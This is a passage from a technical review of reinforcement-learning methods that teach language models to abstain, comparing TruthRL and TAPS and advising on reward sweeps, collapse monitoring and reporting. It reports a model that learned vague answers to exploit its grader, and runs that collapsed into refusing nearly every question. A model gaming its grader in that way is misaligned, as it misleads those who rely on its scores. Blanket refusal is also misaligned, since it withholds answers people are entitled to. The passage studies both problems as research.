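The last figure is modest, since a model that gets 69% of its questions right and reports 69% every time has an average squared error of about 0.21. If the accuracy and the error refer to the same questions, the reports were no better overall than always reporting 69%. Che and colleagues also say that poor reading of the model's confidence, not the reward, was the limiting factor at this scale. Before training, the reported confidence cleared the threshold on only 47% of a group of questions that the model got right more than 90% of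 the time.

Qwen2.5-7B did better, ending with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an average squared error of 0.05, though in a single run. When the same model learned abstention as an action, it had refused almost everything for about 6,000 steps.

In both models, the confidence came from a linear probe, a small trained component that read the model's internal state at the end of the question. The models did not state their confidence in words. Che and colleagues cite research by Kumaran and colleagues suggesting that written confidence follows how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. Training on actual outcomes might correct this, but these experiments did not test that. A probe that reads only the question cannot use anything the model works out while answering.

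### TAPS: training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* introduces TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), which completely separates answering from confidence estimation. TAPS first trains the model with ordinary GRPO, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, a reward that usually teaches models to always guess. A separate estimator then scores each answer, and the system withholds those below a threshold.

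The idea came from asking why TruthRL beats a threshold on the original model. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method declines 30 of them, including 24 that the model would have got wrong. The other 70 answers contain 16 errors, so the risk is 23%. If training also corrects four of those errors, the risk falls to 17%, although the method is no better at choosing what to decline.

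TruthRL's advantage was mostly of this kind. On average, the original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. The figure was about the same, 84.6%, when questions were declined using semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies over repeated samples. The rest of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, which suggests combining ordinary accuracy training with a good uncertainty estimator.

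The researchers compared TAPS with three versions of TruthRL, adjusting the threshold each time so that both methods answered the same share of questions. The probe in the table is a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal state at the end of its response. Each figure is the mean risk across three models and three sets of questions.

| TruthRL's abstention reward a | TruthRL | TAPS with a probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | Original model with a probe |
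|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 27.33% | 25.88% | 26.97% | 31.18% |
| 0 | 26.93% | 26.04% | 27.39% | 31.46% |
| 0.5 | 28.08% | 25.95% | 27.46% | 31.46% |

With the probe, TAPS had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its mean risk was 1.49 points lower. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only model with a built-in reasoning mode, where TAPS had lower risk in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.05 points. On the other two models, TAPS had lower risk in eight of 18 comparisons, and its mean risk was 0.30 points higher. TruthRL's coverage barely changed with its reward, so each setting appears three times in almost the same form and the 27 comparisons are not fully independent.

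TAPS roughly matched TruthRL on two models and beat it on one, which is still a strong result for a method that doesn't require choosing an abstention reward. Its margin over the other methods was larger, with a mean risk 8.1 points below R-Tuning's and 9.4 below UCPO's.

Accuracy training can damage the signals the second stage uses. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but for Llama it often made the model's own confidence much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe held up better because the researchers fitted it again after training. But they fitted and tested it on the same kind of questions, so the results do not show how well it would work on unfamiliar kinds.

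### What the two approaches cost

A varying reward trains the model itself to abstain, so the finished system needs no estimator and can reply "I don't know" without producing an answer first. But each trained model has one typical coverage, and a developer who wants a different one has to train again. The developer also still has to choose settings in place of the abstention reward a, such as KARL's group size and data mixture, TIAR's strength, UCPO's scaling factor or AWA-RL's γ.

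Models trained with these methods can still collapse. The model still chooses abstention as an action, and its questions can still share one gate, so two of the three conditions for collapse remain. KARL, TIAR and UCPO also give no further signal to a model that abstains on everything.

A varying reward also depends on a grader that can recognise abstentions. Gao and colleagues found that when one language model sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, the trained model learned to give vague responses, which could count as correct if they mentioned the right answer and as abstentions if they did not. They now search for phrases such as "I don't know" first and send only the remaining responses to the grader. If the model reports its confidence instead, the grader does not need to recognise abstentions, but giving credit for hedged answers would still distort the reported confidence.

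Applying a threshold after training avoids the collapse because the model never stops answering. Changing the threshold lets the same model serve someone who accepts a 50% chance of error and someone who accepts 10%. However, every question takes extra work, because the system has to produce an answer even when it will withhold it. Semantic entropy also requires ten more samples and a comparison of their meanings. A probe takes little compute to run but must be trained on graded answers.

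The remaining failures come from poor confidence estimates, and severe penalties magnify them. Che and colleagues show that the reward lost to these errors is at most (1 + λ) times the average error in the reported confidence. With an average error of five percentage points, the loss is at most 0.1 per question at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 9. If the estimator cannot rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, no threshold can make the system selective.

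## How to sweep reward values and monitor abstention

A developer who trains with a fixed reward scale must find values that suit the model and the training questions, and notice early when a run is moving toward a degenerate policy. The table lists the main steps and the support for each.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Compare the model's mean accuracy with t* | Theory and collapsed runs from Che and colleagues; untested as a forecast |
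| Space the sweep by t* | Inference from the published sweeps |
| Include a run with a = −1 | Done in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* |
| Use several seeds | Three per setting in the smaller model of Che and colleagues; one in the published sweeps |
| Track coverage on questions the model can answer, and forced-answer accuracy | Done by Che and colleagues |
| Compare average reward with both constant policies | Inference from arithmetic |
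| Rescue a run that has gone wrong | Mostly untested |

### Before training

The developer first needs the starting model's accuracy when it has to answer. One response to each of 1,000 questions gives the mean accuracy to within about three percentage points. Finding which questions the model answers reliably takes far more sampling. To be 95% confident that a question's accuracy exceeds a t* of 81.8%, as Che and colleagues required, a developer needs about 220 correct answers out of 256. Eight correct answers out of eight would show only that the accuracy is above 69%, and with no wrong answers the developer would still need 15 responses to show that it exceeds 81.8%.

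The threshold should be based on how much harm errors do. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, λ is 3, t* is 75% and a is 0.5. Any other reward in the training run can shift this threshold. On the medical questions, Jha and colleagues also rewarded responses for using the required tags. Such a reward does not change t* if answers and abstentions earn it equally often, but it favours abstaining if the model formats "I don't know" more reliably than a long answer.

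The next step is to compare λ with the model's mean accuracy. If the model answers a share p̄ of all questions correctly, answering everything loses reward once λ exceeds p̄/(1 − p̄). That limit is 0.43 for a model with 30% accuracy and 3 for one with 75%. Che and colleagues calculated a similar limit for four public models, using only the questions the models answered, and got 1.17, 1.00, 0.79 and 0.73. A penalty of 1 is therefore at or above the limit for three of the four.

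Training can push a model towards abstaining even when λ is below the limit calculated from the answers the model chooses to give. In one example, a model is right on 53% of the answers it gives, so it earns a positive score with λ = 1. Training still pushes it towards abstaining at first, because the questions it is undecided about answering have the strongest effect on training, and it gets only about 30% of those right.

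Grading errors can also distort the comparison. Each time the grader rejects a correct answer, it lowers the reward by 1 + λ, so with λ = 4.5, wrongly rejecting answers to 10% of the questions understates the average reward for answering by 0.55 per question. Checking a sample of graded answers by hand before training would reveal this problem.

If mean accuracy is below t*, the developer can add easier questions, supply documents, or train the model to report its confidence instead of abstaining. The developer could also start with a low penalty and raise it as accuracy improves, but none of the language-model experiments described here tested this.

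### Choosing the values to sweep

Evenly spaced penalties are a poor choice because their thresholds bunch together at the high end. In the 100-question example, where the model's accuracy is 90%, 45% or 10% depending on the question, penalties of 1, 2 and 5 all have the same best policy of answering 30 questions. Thresholds of 5%, 30%, 70% and 95% (a = −0.9, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.9) would cover all four best policies.

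For a real model, the developer can sort the questions by estimated accuracy and place the thresholds so that a similar number of questions lies between each adjacent pair. The estimates can also be used to forecast coverage. It should roughly equal the share of questions with accuracy above t* if the model ranks its answers perfectly, while a model that cannot rank them should answer either all of the questions or none. A run whose coverage ends far from both forecasts is worth inspecting.

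The sweep should include a run with a = −1, where abstaining and answering wrongly earn the same reward, to show how accurate the model becomes when training gives it no reason to abstain. Without this run, a developer might attribute to the abstention reward a change that any reinforcement learning on these questions would cause. With GRPO, a second run just above −1 would show whether coverage drops suddenly, as it did at a = −0.9 in the factual-question sweep.

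Running three seeds per value is better than running one, but it still gives only a rough estimate of how often runs collapse. The true rate could be as high as 63% if none of the three runs collapses, or as low as 37% if all of them do. Extra seeds are most useful near the values where coverage changes fastest. Using the same seeds at every reward value makes the runs easier to compare.

Short runs can reduce the computing time a sweep needs. The longest 8,000-step run by Che and colleagues took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, but the collapse was visible after ten steps. Short runs would catch early collapses but miss later ones, and they could not show whether a model recovers.

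### Why rising reward can hide a collapse

Suppose the model in the 100-question example trains with a = 0 and begins to abstain at random. The table compares this collapse with the best policy.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Average reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 48 | 52 | −0.04 | 52% |
| Answer a random half | 24 | 26 | −0.02 | 52% |
| Answer a random tenth | 4.8 | 5.2 | −0.004 | 52% |
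| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Answer the 30 best questions | 27 | 3 | +0.24 | 10% |

Reward rises throughout the collapse, and wrong answers fall from 52 to 0. Only coverage and risk show that the model has learned nothing about which questions to answer.

A harsher penalty makes the reward curve of a collapsing model look even better. With λ = 4.5, the average reward is −1.86 for answering everything, 0 for answering nothing and +0.135 for the best policy. A model that collapses to answering nothing therefore achieves 93% of the possible rise in reward, compared with 14% when λ = 1. A developer who does not know the best possible reward could easily mistake this collapse for a successful run.

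A useful baseline is the better of the two constant policies. On the (+1, a, −1) scale, always abstaining earns a reward of a, and always answering earns 2p̄ − 1. A run that does not beat this baseline has gained nothing from choosing when to answer. The table compares the medical exam runs of Jha and colleagues with this baseline, with p̄ set to the untrained model's accuracy when it has no "I don't know" option.

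| Model | a | Average reward | Always abstaining | Always answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | −0.25 | −0.02 | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| Granite | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Granite | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Qwen | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Qwen | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Abstention in the sweep rose smoothly with a, but two of the Qwen runs earned less than the untrained model would have earned by answering everything. The shortfalls are well within the sampling error of a test with about 100 questions. They also depend on the choice of baseline, since both runs beat the 0.21 that the trained Qwen model earned by answering everything at a = −0.5. Ideally, p̄ would be the current model's forced-answer accuracy, because training can change how well a model answers.

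### What to log during training

The overall abstention rate doesn't show whether a model is declining the right questions. In the mixture used by Che and colleagues, 80% of the questions were not worth answering, so an abstention rate of 80% could mean that the model was declining exactly those questions, or that it was partway through a collapse into abstaining on everything.

The developer should log coverage separately on a held-out set of questions that the starting model answers reliably. In their experiments, Che and colleagues counted a run as collapsing if the median answer probability on such questions fell below half its starting value at consecutive checkpoints. If a model can refuse in many different ways, the developer has to estimate the answer probability from samples.

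Forced-answer accuracy on the same questions shows whether coverage fell because the model lost knowledge. If it did, changing the abstention reward will not help.

Counting uniform groups by type is useful because groups of correct answers and groups of abstentions indicate very different behavior. Among mixed groups, Gao and colleagues connect a rising share with only abstentions and wrong answers to the abstention trap. If the algorithm discards uniform groups, the developer needs to count abstentions before filtering. For example, a model that answers 0.1% of the time almost never produces more than one answer in a group of eight, so the groups left after filtering would show a coverage of about 12.5%, more than 100 times the true figure.

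The KL curve can also be misleading. Che and colleagues show that the total divergence has three parts: the change in how often the model answers, the change in its answers weighted by how often it answers, and the change in its refusals weighted by how often it refuses. A drift of 5 units in the content of the answers adds 4.4 to the total at 88% coverage but only 0.005 at 0.1%. Total divergence could therefore fall while the model collapses, so a developer needs to log the parts separately.

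The developer should also test tasks that are not in the training data, because a rise in abstention may appear only there. After training with a fixed ternary reward, the Llama model of Gao and colleagues still answered nearly every GSM8K problem. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, its abstention rate rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, and correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

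### How often to check

Some published evaluation schedules are too slow to catch a collapse that takes ten steps. Jha and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and evaluated the model every 20. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* reports evaluating Qwen3-8B every 50 steps and the other two models every 100. A run with 10,000 training questions, 128 questions per step and eight passes through the data lasts about 625 steps, so evaluating every 100 steps gives six evaluations. PopQA has half as many training questions, so the same schedule gives three.

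A collapse that takes ten steps in one paper's setup might take much longer in another's, because batch sizes and learning rates differ. But if a run abstains on everything and then partly recovers between two evaluations, the change would look gradual on any of these schedules.

Logging abstention at every step adds almost no overhead, because the grader has already labelled every sampled response. The runs with 128 questions per step and five responses to each produce 640 labelled responses per step. If the developer marks reliably answered training questions in advance, the same responses also give a rough estimate of coverage on those questions.

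Held-out checks take more compute, so they should be frequent at first and rarer later. Che and colleagues, for example, checked at steps 10 and 13, but thousands of steps later they left long gaps, such as the one between steps 6,310 and 7,943 in which the 7B model recovered. They also saved enough information to recreate earlier versions of a model exactly, so they could later run the compute-heavy forced-answer tests at the steps where the collapse had occurred.

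### When abstention surges or disappears

A surge in abstention needs no response if coverage on the reliable questions stays steady. If that coverage falls while forced-answer accuracy stays high, waiting is risky because the model may not recover. The λ = 10 puzzle run in *Honesty over Accuracy* and the 7B model of Che and colleagues recovered, but the three 1.5B models had not recovered by step 8,000.

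Changing the abstention reward may have little effect once most groups contain only abstentions. Larger groups are a compute-intensive remedy. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, 77.4% of groups of 256 responses still contain no answer, and each question requires 32 times as many responses as with groups of eight.

It is probably safer to return to a checkpoint from before the surge in abstention and change the training setup. Possible changes include a lower penalty, easier questions, a larger batch, a binary reward on some questions and the reverse KL, although support for the reverse KL is only theoretical. Gao and colleagues avoided complete abstention in their runs with larger batches or a partly binary reward, but they used these settings from the start, so it is unclear whether the same changes could rescue a run that is already collapsing.

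If abstention disappears instead, the developer should first check whether any identifiable group of questions has an accuracy below t*, because if none does, answering every question is the correct policy. If there is such a group, a higher abstention reward can help only while the model still samples some abstentions. After that, the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint or reintroduce abstentions through supervised training.

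The right amount of supervised abstention is uncertain. After 30% random "I don't know" labels reduced accuracy, Jha and colleagues suggested using 10–20%, and 20–30% for R-Tuning, but they tested neither range. Gao and colleagues propose, as future work, switching between their two training stages according to the model's current performance. Coverage on reliable questions would be a natural trigger for the switch.

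### Comparing and reporting the results

A model can give fewer wrong answers without abstaining well. When the model in the 100-question example abstained on a random half of the questions, its wrong answers fell from 52 to 26, but its risk stayed at 52%. Jha and colleagues report "abstention recall", which is the number of abstentions divided by the sum of abstentions and wrong answers. This metric has the same weakness, since abstaining on a random half of the questions scores 66% and abstaining on every question scores 100%.

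*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* traces the problem to the value that each measure implicitly gives an abstention. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the rate of wrong answers counts it as a correct one, and accuracy minus the rate of wrong answers places it halfway between the two. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second gives far more correct answers (72% of all questions against 4.95%) but also more wrong ones (8% against 0.05%). These rates don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, since the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

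Developers can compare models' risk (the error rate among answered questions) at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). If the trained model answers 300 of 1,000 questions, the developer has a reference model answer all 1,000, ranks its answers by confidence and keeps the top 300. The model with fewer errors among its 300 answers has the lower risk. Lower risk can come from more accurate answers or from better selection of which questions to answer, so it helps to also report each model's accuracy when it has to answer every question.

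Two models that both learned to abstain can be compared in a similar way, by withholding the least confident answers from the model with higher coverage. When the researchers tried such a filter on a TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B, it could lower the model's coverage but not raise it, because the model had produced no answers to the questions it declined.

Comparisons of average reward depend on the penalty for wrong answers. Che and colleagues rescored published test results with different penalties and found that a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39% at a penalty of about 0.83. Reporting counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers apply their own penalty.

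The grader also affects the result. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* used one language model to grade responses during training and another for the final test, so that a model could not benefit from learning the training grader's weaknesses. The final grader agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 responses. Of its 27 errors, 25 were correct answers that it rejected. The researchers then excluded any question on which one of the methods produced an invalid response, such as endless repetition, to avoid penalising the untrained models, which produced most of the invalid responses. A developer who does this should report how many questions it removes, because invalid responses are failures too.

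Finally, the test set has to be large enough. A measured rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 questions and about three with 1,000. Risk is less certain than coverage because it depends only on the questions the model answers. If a model answers 20 of 100 questions and gets half of them wrong, the margin on its risk is about 22 points. These margins don't include differences between training runs, so a report should list the results for each seed separately. An average coverage of 50% could come from two runs that each answer half of the questions, or from one that answers everything and one that answers nothing.
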